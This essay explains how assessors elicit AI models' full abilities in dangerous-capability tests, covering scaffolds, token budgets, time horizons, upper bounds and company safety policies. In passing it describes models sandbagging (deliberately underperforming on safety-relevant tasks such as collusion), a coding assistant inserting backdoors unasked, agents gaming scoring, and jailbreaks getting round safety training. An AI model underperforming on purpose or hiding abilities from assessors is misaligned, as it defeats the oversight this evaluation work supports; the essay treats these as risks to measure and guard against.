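# How much effort it takes to elicit an AI model's full abilities during assessment

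## What elicitation is and why a low score does not show a lack of ability

Capability elicitation means bringing out the best performance a trained AI model can give on a task. Assessors do this when they test a model for dangerous abilities, usually before its developer releases it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for skill in cyberattacks, knowledge of chemistry and biology, and autonomy, which includes doing AI research and copying themselves across computers without human help. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many developers of the most advanced models have committed to choosing their safeguards by measured capability. A model that does badly on the tests may therefore be released with weaker safeguards.

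That decision is sound only if the bad result comes from the model's lack of ability and not from the test. A model that fails with one set of instructions and tools may succeed with another, and the people who later use or steal it will not keep to the assessor's set-up. Assessors disagree about how much work it takes to rule out the test as the cause, and about whether stronger models need more work.

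A model's capability is what it can do under some feasible set-up, as distinct from what it did in one test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes the same distinction, between competence and performance, and uses a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin: a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". No test measures this directly. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, compares safety tests to laboratory experiments, which also measure one thing under particular conditions and leave the rest to be inferred. Someone who cannot name the capital of Laos may still pick Vientiane from a list of four cities, so the two questions give different evidence about what that person knows.

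### The parts of a test

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To test whether it can break into a network or repair a program, the assessor has to build the rest of the set-up around it.

The prompt is the text the assessor gives the model, which contains the task, the rules and perhaps some advice. Tools are programs the model can call, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or a web browser. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that connects the model to its tools, keeps track of long work and lets the model act in steps. The simplest common scaffold, ReAct, runs a loop in which the model takes an action and sees the result before taking the next. Triframe is more elaborate. Before every action, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Triframe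 then carries out only the action with the highest rating. A standard scaffold is a general-purpose scaffold that the assessor uses unchanged across models and tasks.

The token budget is the amount of text that the model may read and write on one attempt before the test stops. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) puts the usual limit at about 16,000 tokens for one set of medical questions and at up to 16 million for one set of software repairs. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. It changes the model itself, so it requires deeper access than a prompt does. Assessors can use it to teach a model a tool's format or to stop it from refusing a task.

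Elicitation covers all of these. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also includes generating several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of a model criticise one another's work. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training computation would have. Elicitation effort is the researcher time, computation and model access that the assessor devotes to this work.

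*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures how well models work unaided, tests a new model. Its staff first get access to the model and learn how it behaves. They then run it on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and repair spurious failures, meaning failures that a small, general fix would remove and that reveal little about capability. They do this before moving to the test set, a larger and separate group of tasks, because tuning the set-up on the test tasks could inflate the model's score. They run each test task six times independently, for about 1,000 runs in all, each with a limit on tokens and time. Afterwards they look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring, and they check whether it had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

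### Time horizons

METR expresses the result as a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate such as 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the measure, hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and timed them on most of the 170 tasks in the suite. The tasks run from recognising which of four files is a shell script (three seconds) through fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) to rewriting a financial backtesting tool so that it runs thirty times faster (eight hours). For each combination of model and scaffold, Kwa and colleagues then fitted the curve

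p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For OpenAI's o3, among the strongest models at the time, h came out at about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter.

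The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, which is usually several times less than a person needs. Models also don't switch sharply from success to failure at their horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By May 2026, the strongest models were exceeding the range METR could measure, and METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours.

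h depends on the set-up as well as the model, so a different scaffold or a larger budget can produce a different h for the same model.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model can do a task if it succeeds in some feasible set-up, so one success is enough to show the ability. To show that the model lacks the ability, an assessor would have to establish that it fails in every feasible set-up, but can try only a few of them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because no principled method shows whether an assessor has elicited everything the model can do. More training, a better scaffold, a new way of interacting with the model or more tokens might each turn a failure into a success. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a model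 may fail simply because its token budget ran out. A model may also deliberately perform below its ability, which assessors call sandbagging. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) could describe it as common knowledge in the field that tests can show an ability but cannot rule one out.

Successes can also mislead. METR's elicitation guidelines list cases in which the model has memorised a published solution, a scoring bug rewards a wrong answer, or a lucky guess earns a high mark. Even a genuine success shows only that the model can do the task, not how often it will. These problems are manageable because the assessor can examine the successful run, whereas no single record could show that an untried set-up would fail.

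If a skilled team spends weeks on a model and it still fails, that is better evidence of inability than a failure on the first prompt, although it is not proof. Assessors do not always need proof. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle settle whether people can misuse a current model, provided that the assessors are better at drawing out its abilities than any attacker would be, but they doubt that present-day tests meet that condition. A report that a model failed is therefore weak evidence unless it also describes how much effort the assessors made.

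### A sentence that changed the scores

In the best-known demonstration, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues gave language models arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve. In the baseline condition, the model had to answer straight away. In the other, the researchers added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then fed that reasoning back with a second prompt asking for the final answer. With the same model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of problems called MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

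The wording mattered a lot. "Let's think" alone reached 57.5% on MultiArith, while "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as adding nothing. The full sentence did not help on every task. On one set of common-sense questions, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

The original GPT-3 is a better example of an ability that nobody noticed for years than text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had released only weeks before these experiments. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users in June 2020, and Kojima and colleagues tested it in the spring of 2022. They tested four sizes of the model, measured by the number of parameters (the numerical values set during training). They also tried prompts containing eight solved examples, with and without the reasoning written out. The last column below is the best score in each row minus the plain-question score.

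| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Plain question | "Step by step" | Eight examples, answers only | Eight examples with reasoning | Gap, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 2.0% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 4.3% | 3.2 points |
| 1.3 billion | 1.3% | 2.2% | 5.2% | 1.8% | 3.9 points |
| 6.7 billion | 1.5% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 4.8 points |
| 175 billion | 3.3% | 19.0% | 8.1% | 44.3% | 41.0 points |

An assessor who asked the plain questions in 2020 would have found that all four models could hardly do the problems and that they differed little from one another. In 2022 that conclusion still held for the three small models, but for the largest it was wrong by at least 41 percentage points. Revealing the error took only a different prompt, with no new training. In this evidence, which covers one family of models and one kind of problem, the plain questions led to an underestimate of only the strongest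 model.

After 2022, developers began training models to reason before they answer, building in a technique that assessors previously had to find themselves. McFadyen and colleagues ran the six models in their main experiment with this built-in reasoning switched on. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought elicitation might become easier in the same way for tasks that require a model to act on its own, since developers would train for such tasks directly and the models would rely less on scaffolds. They called this prediction very uncertain.

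### The question in exact terms

Let S(m, e) be the score of model m on a fixed set of tasks after elicitation effort e, counting the best result so far, so that more effort can never lower it. Let S*(m) be the score that m would reach under the best feasible elicitation. The elicitation gap is

S*(m) − S(m, e).

Evaluators already normally treat a score as a function of the resources used. METR (2026) does so in a note on measures of ability, where the resource may be money, time or tokens. S*(m) is harder to handle because nobody observes it. The best score anyone has reached is only a lower bound on it, so the table gives each gap as "at least" the stated amount.

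Suppose we fix a standard effort e₀, such as one ordinary scaffold with one ordinary token budget. We can then ask whether the gap S*(m) − S(m, e₀) grows or shrinks as models get stronger. We can also ask how the smallest effort that keeps the gap within an assessor's tolerance τ changes from weaker models to stronger ones. These questions can have different answers, because a gap can be very large at the standard effort and still take almost no effort to narrow once somebody knows how. For example, the best MultiArith score that Kojima and colleagues got from text-davinci-002 was 93.0%, with eight worked solutions in the prompt. Asking the plain question therefore left a gap of at least 75.3 points, and adding one sentence cut the known part of that gap to 14.3 points.

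Assessors have reported two findings that seem to conflict. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI finds that scores at a fixed token budget understate models more and more as they improve. METR finds that elaborate scaffolds add little to its simple ones. METR (2026) tested two current models in the coding products that their developers had built for them, and neither model clearly beat its result in METR's general-purpose scaffolds. Both findings could be right, because they concern different parts of effort e. AISI varied how much the model could read and write, whereas METR varied the software around it.

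## Deciding what the upper bound has to cover

The size of the elicitation gap depends on what counts as feasible elicitation, and that depends on who will use the model. A subscriber to a chatbot can write prompts and attach tools. A criminal group that has stolen a copy of the model can also retrain it, and the developer can do the same with better staff and far more computation. What is feasible also changes over time. By 2022, people had learned to get much more from GPT-3 than they could in 2020, although the model itself had not changed.

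The best score that feasible elicitation would reach, S*(m), therefore needs two more terms. Let S*(m, a, T) be the best score that actor a could get from model m, with the access that a has, at any time up to date T. An upper bound is a level B for which the assessor claims that

S*(m, a, T) ≤ B.

"Full abilities" has no definite meaning until the assessor specifies the level of access, a, and the time limit, T. More access or a later date can raise the level of ability that the bound has to cover but never lower it, so a bound that holds for subscribers over six months may be too low for people who steal the model and use it for two years.

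### Limits on people and limits on the model

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is a paper from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely when nobody can be sure of their intentions. It starts from a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways into software) that a model inserts into a company's code each month. The assessor builds a test task that resembles the harmful one. The problem then has two parts: getting the model's best performance on the test task, and extrapolating from that to the original measure.

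Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a person could get out of the model by prompting, scaffolding or retraining it. For a coding assistant, this covers a user who tries hard to get malicious code from it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model itself might do when inputs in real use trigger dangerous behaviour that the test did not. This covers a coding assistant that starts inserting backdoors, unasked, once it is working on a real company's software.

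For both bounds, the assessor uses a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the person or model it represents. Where people are the threat, the stand-in is a red team, a group that plays the attacker. Redwood Research considers this case fairly simple, since the assessor only has to compare labour and skill. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might use the model, and each contractor is likely to be more skilled. The world's open-source developers would outdo such a team, but the team can read whatever they publish, just as a terrorist can. To account for methods published after its test, the team has to test again.

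Bounding the model's own behaviour is harder because there is no headcount to compare. One approach is to prompt a helpful-only version of the model, which the developer has trained to carry out every request. The assessor then has to assume that they have listed every plausible reason for the model to underperform, that the helpful-only training removed most of them, and that the rest are unlikely. The training probably would remove a reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance would show up on many of the training tasks. But a model that held back only on the few tasks that matter most for safety might keep doing so.

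The other approach is to fine-tune the model on tasks like the dangerous one. This works if the model underperforms in training whenever it would underperform in the test, and if the training penalises and removes that behaviour. In an example from Redwood Research, a developer splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between a training set and a test set. If the model underperforms only on a task about collusion, and that task is in the test set, the training never penalises the underperformance. Training also fails when people cannot recognise the model's best work or demonstrate anything as good. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to copy the humans might well do worse.

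An assessor may need both bounds for the same model, and neither implies the other. A red team can show that no plausible attacker gets dangerous help from a model and still learn little about what the model would do unprompted inside the developer's own systems.

### Four actors and the effort each demands

An ordinary user of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, can write prompts, run a public scaffold and pay for more tokens. To bound what this user could achieve, an assessor needs a good standard scaffold, ample tokens and someone skilled at prompting. If safety training makes the model refuse a dangerous task, the assessor can't tell whether it could do the task, and users do find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round that training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, therefore assumed that jailbreaks were possible and required tests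 on models without the safety training. This gives the assessor an advantage over the user. The bound can still fail if the developer later adds a tool or raises a usage limit, because users then have a set-up that nobody tested.

A well-funded group with the same access can spend much more. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a realistic team of this sort as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Such a team could write a scaffold for a single task, run it thousands of times and have its own specialists do the parts the model gets wrong. To match it, an assessor needs subject experts, task-specific tuning and a very large token budget. The 2025 policy allowed a less demanding alternative, in which researchers had enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers". Extrapolating requires knowing how scores rise with spending,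 which is difficult for strong models. AISI found that a fixed token budget understates models' abilities more and more as they improve. This matters most for a well-funded group, which is not limited to the assessor's budget.

Someone who holds a model's weights (its parameters) can remove its refusals, train it on any examples they like and run it unobserved. Testing the model with only a scaffold and a prompt does not adequately cover what that person could do. The assessor has to fine-tune the model for the dangerous task itself. Because the developer cannot take the weights back, the assessor also has to allow for methods that do not exist yet.

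The upper bound has to cover much more for a public release than for a theft. The assessor can at least estimate a thief's money and skill, and in 2025 Anthropic included headroom for a model stolen in the months after testing. Once a developer publishes the weights, the bound has to cover what everyone who does machine-learning research could achieve, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer could build a stand-in for all of them. Redwood usually recommends testing under present conditions and repeating the test as scaffolds and training methods improve. That works only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can still act on a bad result. For published weights, T has no end, and a later test comes too late for the developer to prevent the harm it reveals.

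The fourth actor is the developer's own staff, who have every kind of access and go on improving the model after the assessment, so the assessor has to forecast those improvements. In 2025, Anthropic required informal forecasts of how much more training and elicitation would raise the results before the next full round. It also called for a new assessment once six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. It used calendar time because it had no better way to estimate the methods' effect. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" meant to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If progress is fast enough to use up the buffer, Google may test more often or move the thresholds.

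Google may judge a model's ability to do AI research partly by how much its models have sped up its own work. It accepts that outsiders may generally put far more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than it puts into assessing them, and concludes that tests should be conservative. But it does not expect any outside group to try much harder than its own staff to advance machine-learning research. Relying partly on staff experience is reasonable, since people who use a model every day try many more set-ups than a test team could. However, their experience shows only what they have achieved so far, and they have little experience with a new model.

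### What the rules and company policies require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets requirements for elicitation in an appendix. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises them. Companies that sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The elicitation must also match the capabilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the developer expects people to use it. The appendix lists inference-time computation, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as things an assessor might adapt.

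Matching the misuse actor is effectively the same as Redwood's human-bounding elicitation. Matching the expected context covers only part of Redwood's other bound, because inputs the developer did not expect may bring out dangerous behaviour.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) makes an exception that lets a developer use less advanced methods where these can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale. This saves pointless work when a model is small and plainly weak. The exception is circular for a model near the frontier, because the developer would need a trustworthy finding that the model lacks the relevant abilities before deciding to skip the methods that make such a finding trustworthy.

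Signing the Code of Practice is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026.

Assessments must also account for how long a finding stays valid. European Commission guidelines, which METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes, call for continuous risk assessment throughout a model's life. METR's draft, based mainly on the Code, sets a schedule for this. The developer runs light tests at each doubling of effective compute (a measure that combines computation with better training methods), after each phase of later training and before giving the model new tools. It also reassesses its most capable models in full at least every six months. One exception is for a model whose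 capabilities, tendencies and permitted uses have not changed since the last report to the EU. Developers should read that exception narrowly, because people can learn to get more from an unchanged model.

Company policies vary more. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that seven of twelve policies commit to full elicitation: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic was included because its 2025 policy required researchers to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model even with the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. Otherwise, Anthropic would treat the model as having passed the threshold.

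The version in force since July 2026 contains no such standard. Anthropic now promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, and publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The new policy gives more detail about which actors a safety argument must cover. For the most capable models, these include teams backed by leading states, people who steal the weights, and malicious employees with the highest level of access. Anthropic keeps separate documents for its legal duties, so the policy may not include all of the company's commitments.

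This continued an earlier loosening. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required assessors to use 1% of compute for elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer below the danger level. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these numbers with a general duty to match the effort expected of adversaries. It argued that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not support a precise buffer. Anthropic described the science fairly, but the change leaves outsiders with less to check.

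Google says it seeks to apply "appropriate" scaffolding, computation and other aids for each threat, so that its assessment covers both the model and the systems people are likely to build with it. It does not say how much effort is appropriate. It requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. Later versions need one only if they are materially more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier case for safety.

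OpenAI still works from its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of the company's approach in May, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the central statement on elicitation, that OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound on its abilities. OpenAI therefore tests repeatedly, running cheap automated evaluations often and thorough "deep dives" less often. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now improves models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run, so one large test per training run would miss some of the gains. The *Preparedness Framework* also lists "research categories", including long-range autonomy and sandbagging, for which OpenAI is still developing elicitation techniques.

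Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve such policies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries like aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, and that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even when the model hasn't changed. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. The median was 21% on the part of the grading that includes continued monitoring and comparing results with thresholds. A company that matched the best policy on each criterion in that part would have scored 54%.

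These grades predate the 2026 texts from Anthropic and Google, and they measure what companies have promised, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues' objection to phrases such as "as appropriate" still applies to the newer texts, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise worded that way. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but the state has very little to enforce if the framework promises only appropriate elicitation.

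### Whether any upper bound is possible

All these rules presuppose that an assessor can say something about the most a model could do. Barnett and Thiergart's objection was that tests give only lower bounds, because nobody can search every prompt, tool and training method. The number of people searching makes this worse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a month of one person's work has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a set-up that brings out a dangerous ability, and that each attempt is independent. After n person-months, the chance that someone has found it is

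1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

Ten assessors working for a month have about a 0.1% chance of finding such a set-up, while users who put in 100,000 person-months between them are almost certain to find one. If the assessor claims that no one will ever find one, the objection is correct.

Few decisions need that claim. With the same numbers, a single group that spends 50 person-months has about a 0.5% chance of finding the set-up itself, and an assessor could reasonably report that to a decision-maker. The estimate no longer holds if another user finds the set-up and publishes it. The date T therefore matters, and a developer that can still change or withdraw a model is in a better position than one that has released the weights.

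An assessor with better access also does not have to search in the way users do. Fine-tuning adjusts the model directly towards success on the task, so the assessor may reach an ability without ever discovering the prompt that would have revealed it. A version without refusals saves the time that users spend on jailbreaks. With these advantages the assessor can try for a probabilistic bound, for example

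Pr(S*(m, a, T) ≤ B) ≥ 95%.

To estimate the upper bound, the assessor records how the score rises with effort, projects the score at ten or a hundred times that effort, and adds an allowance for techniques that nobody has invented yet. The assessor can check earlier forecasts against what users later achieved.

The reliability of the 95% figure depends on how regular the returns to elicitation are. If a well-tested model gains a little from each new technique, and less each time, past gains are a good guide to future ones. If a new technique occasionally multiplies the performance of some models and does nothing for others, the allowance has to be so wide that the bound is useless. The evidence so far includes both patterns. METR's finding that elaborate scaffolds add little to simple ones suggests regular returns. The jump in the largest GPT-3's arithmetic scores is an example of an irregular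 gain that a forecaster in 2020 would have missed.

Better access also helps only if assessors use it. In a 2024 review kept in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and taking the best of several answers. It judged the risk of serious under-elicitation to be low, but the model's own developers, who had complete access, had still left out a method that researchers had published two years earlier. The same review reported that finishing one round three days late had improved the elicitation, and Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

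The reply to the objection therefore holds for a named actor using a hosted model over a period of months, provided that the assessors have put in more effort than that actor would. It fails when the weights are published. In cases between these, developers sometimes decline to give a bound. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is the level at which OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

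Neither statement shows that stronger models are harder to elicit. An assessor can rule out that a model has reached a threshold only if its measured score plus the possible elicitation gap is below that threshold. As scores rise towards the threshold, a gap that didn't affect the conclusion before will start to affect it, even if the gap hasn't grown.

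## How to compare the elicitation gap between weaker and stronger models

Suppose an assessor tests a weak model and a strong one, first with a standard set-up and then after serious elicitation, and both improve. Whether the stronger model has the wider gap depends partly on the unit the assessor uses to measure improvement. It can also depend on the choice of tasks and how the assessor divides effort between the models.

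### Units for the same improvement

Comparing a model's success rates under the standard set-up and after elicitation measures only the known part of the elicitation gap.

Most papers report the gain in percentage points, 100(q − p). A related measure is the share of failures removed, (q − p)/(1 − p).

The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and the gain in log-odds is

Δ = ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p)).

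Moving from 50% to 73% adds about one unit of log-odds, and so does moving from 95% to 98%. Log-odds therefore give more weight to small changes near 0% or 100%.

The time horizon follows from the curve that Kwa and colleagues fitted. If every task takes a skilled person time t, the 50% horizon h satisfies

ln h = ln t + (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p)).

An assessor can report the change in horizon in hours, h_after − h_before, or as a ratio, h_after/h_before. If elicitation leaves the slope β unchanged, the ratio equals exp(Δ/β), so for a given β it depends only on the gain in log-odds, Δ. The change in hours also depends on the initial horizon.

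Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to improve performance as much as the elicitation does. If a model trained with computation C reaches performance q with the elicitation, and would have needed C′ to reach q without it, the gain is C′/C.

In this invented example, elicitation lifts a weak model from 20% to 40% and a strong one from 80% to 92%. Every task takes a skilled person one hour, and time horizons at 80% success are a fifth of those at 50%, in the middle of the range Kwa and colleagues found. The strong model was trained with 100 times as much computation as the weak one. Estimating C′ requires an assumption about how scores rise with training computation, and the table uses two. One is an S-shaped curve, where each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount of log-odds, and the other is a straight line, where it adds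 the same number of percentage points. Both pass through the two models' original scores.

| Unit | Weak model, 20% to 40% | Strong model, 80% to 92% | Gap for the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 12 | Smaller |
| Share of failures removed | 25% | 60% | Larger |
| Log-odds | 0.98 | 1.06 | Slightly larger |
| Horizon, change in time | 25 minutes (12 to 37 minutes) | 12 hours (5 to 17 hours) | Far larger |
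| Horizon, ratio | 3.1 | 3.4 | Slightly larger |
| Compute-equivalent gain, S-shaped curve | 5.1 | 5.8 | Slightly larger |
| Compute-equivalent gain, straight line | 4.6 | 2.5 | Smaller |

An assessor could truthfully report from the same four scores that the gap shrank by almost half, hardly changed, or grew nearly thirtyfold. The right unit depends on the decision. Hours would matter most if a developer's danger threshold were a ten-hour horizon, because the strong model would fall safely below the threshold on the standard test and well above it with better elicitation. Log-odds and the horizon ratio are better for judging whether elicitation affects stronger models more, because they do not automatically shrink as scores approach 100%.

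A claim that the gap widens as models get stronger is much safer if it holds in both points and log-odds. In the GPT-3 results of Kojima and colleagues, for example, the known gap was far larger in points for the largest model than for the smallest, and also larger in log-odds (3.15 against 0.99).

### Extra training computation as a unit

Compute-equivalent gain is attractive because it puts results from unrelated tests on one scale. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare techniques as different as web browsing and prompting.

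Davidson and colleagues drew only on published results, looking for cases where a small model using a technique beat a larger model without it. In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a fine-tuned copy chose the best. This method outscored a version with 175 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to answer directly. The larger model took about 26 times as much computation to train, so the technique helped as much as increasing training computation at least 26-fold.

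Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed gave a gain above 5, and some gave more than 20. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But the gain varied widely with the task. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, gained more than 20 on maths and factual questions and nothing on translation, although it had a translation tool. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting, a straight-line fit gave a gain of 1.2 million on a maths test. Davidson and colleagues thought some of the gains estimated from such fits were implausibly high.

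Even the moderate figures are probably too high. Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest gain they found on each test, and researchers who invent a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does well. Step-by-step prompting, for example, had an estimated gain of about 9 or more on several tests with PaLM, a family of Google models. But the largest PaLM had too little training for its size, which made extra computation look less useful than it was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with another family of models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On those seven, the benefit did not noticeably grow between models of 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. On the eighth, a set of algebra questions called Aqua, step-by-step prompting raised the larger model's score by more than ten points, but the estimate was a meaningless 0.05 because the larger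 model did worse than the smaller one.

Compute-equivalent gain depends on how much training computation helps as well as on how much elicitation helps, so it can be enormous on a test where bigger models barely improve, such as Aqua. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that scores before post-training (the later training that turns a raw model into a usable one) often fail to rise with computation across different model families. The best scores attainable after post-training rise much more consistently. The unit also fails when a scaffold lets a model do something no bare model can, such as run code, because then no value of C′ would be enough.

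Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at only one scale, so we can't tell from their figures whether it grows with the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies training methods, expresses the gain as a function f(C) of training computation instead of a single number. Elicitation researchers would need a similar function, and to estimate it they would need each technique's results on models of several sizes.

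Forecasters have mostly used the measure instead to estimate how fast elicitation improves over time. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos reduced the published gains to fit an "average task" and discounted techniques that overlap. They estimated roughly a tenfold increase a year, or between fourfold and fortyfold under other assumptions about overlap. Part of that growth came from techniques that used more computation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a lower, informal estimate from Anthropic of threefold a year.

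Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* put the gain from training models to reason at about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. For one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain was four times higher on a maths competition than on a set of science questions.

Lifland and colleagues concluded that compute-equivalent gain has "serious flaws" and tentatively recommended tracking raw performance instead. Their advice is also sound for comparing weak and strong models, because in the invented example the choice of curve alone decided which model had the larger gap. Compute-equivalent gain can still convey roughly how much a technique matters.

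### How the choice of tasks changes the result

A model that already scores 90% on a test can gain at most ten points from better elicitation. As models improve on a fixed test, the gap in points must eventually close, even if elicitation still adds abilities that the test is too easy to detect. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers, newer models tended to gain less from the extra submissions on two of the five tests. This fits with newer models solving more tasks on the first attempt, which leaves them fewer to gain. An assessor should rule out this ceiling effect before drawing conclusions from a narrowing gap, including the convergence that AISI saw on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks.

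Switching to log-odds helps only if the assessor knows the highest achievable score. Suppose six of every 100 tasks in the invented example are faulty and unsolvable. Without those tasks, the strong model goes from 80 to 92 out of 94, and its log-odds gain is 2.09 instead of 1.06. The weak model's gain barely changes, from 0.98 to 1.01. Because a few faulty tasks can determine the result of the comparison when scores are near the top of a test, harder tasks would help assessors more than a better formula.

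Very hard tasks cause the opposite error. If the weak model scores zero both before and after elicitation, its measured gap is zero, and a gap seems to appear only once a model can solve a few tasks. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that larger models gain more from each extra token on hard, long tasks, while smaller models gain more on easy ones. Testing only one kind of task could therefore make either larger or smaller models seem to gain more. The test should include tasks that the weakest model sometimes solves and tasks that the strongest sometimes fails.

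A test can also exaggerate the elicitation gap for one generation of models if its makers used those models to filter the tasks. Kwa and colleagues note that the makers of HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam filtered their questions against the best models of the time. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task in a large pool, and the test's makers run it once and keep only the tasks it failed. If they run the same model again, unchanged, it will solve about half of those tasks. An assessor who used the first run as the baseline would wrongly attribute a gain of roughly 50 percentage points to elicitation.

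A fresh baseline removes that error but not the whole bias. The remaining tasks still over-represent those that generation of models failed in its standard set-up, possibly because of a confusing instruction or a missing tool as well as real difficulty. Elicitation that clarifies the instruction or supplies the tool will look unusually effective for the models used in the filtering.

### Equal effort at several levels

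McFadyen and colleagues' experiment is a good template for a fair comparison. They tested three successive models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) with the same tasks, scaffold, prompts and token limits. Each model made five independent attempts at every task under each of two feedback conditions. The researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded, so they could compare the models at any budget up to the limit.

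McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether the mix of solved tasks had distorted their results. Newer models solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens, so averaging over all the tasks each model solved could make the newer ones look less efficient than they are. They therefore repeated that analysis on only the tasks that all the models could solve. This left 71 of 100 tasks on SWE-Bench Pro but only four of twelve on FrontierMath, too few to analyse. Comparing models on identical tasks is fairer, but it excludes the hardest tasks, on which a strong model is most likely to have hidden ability.

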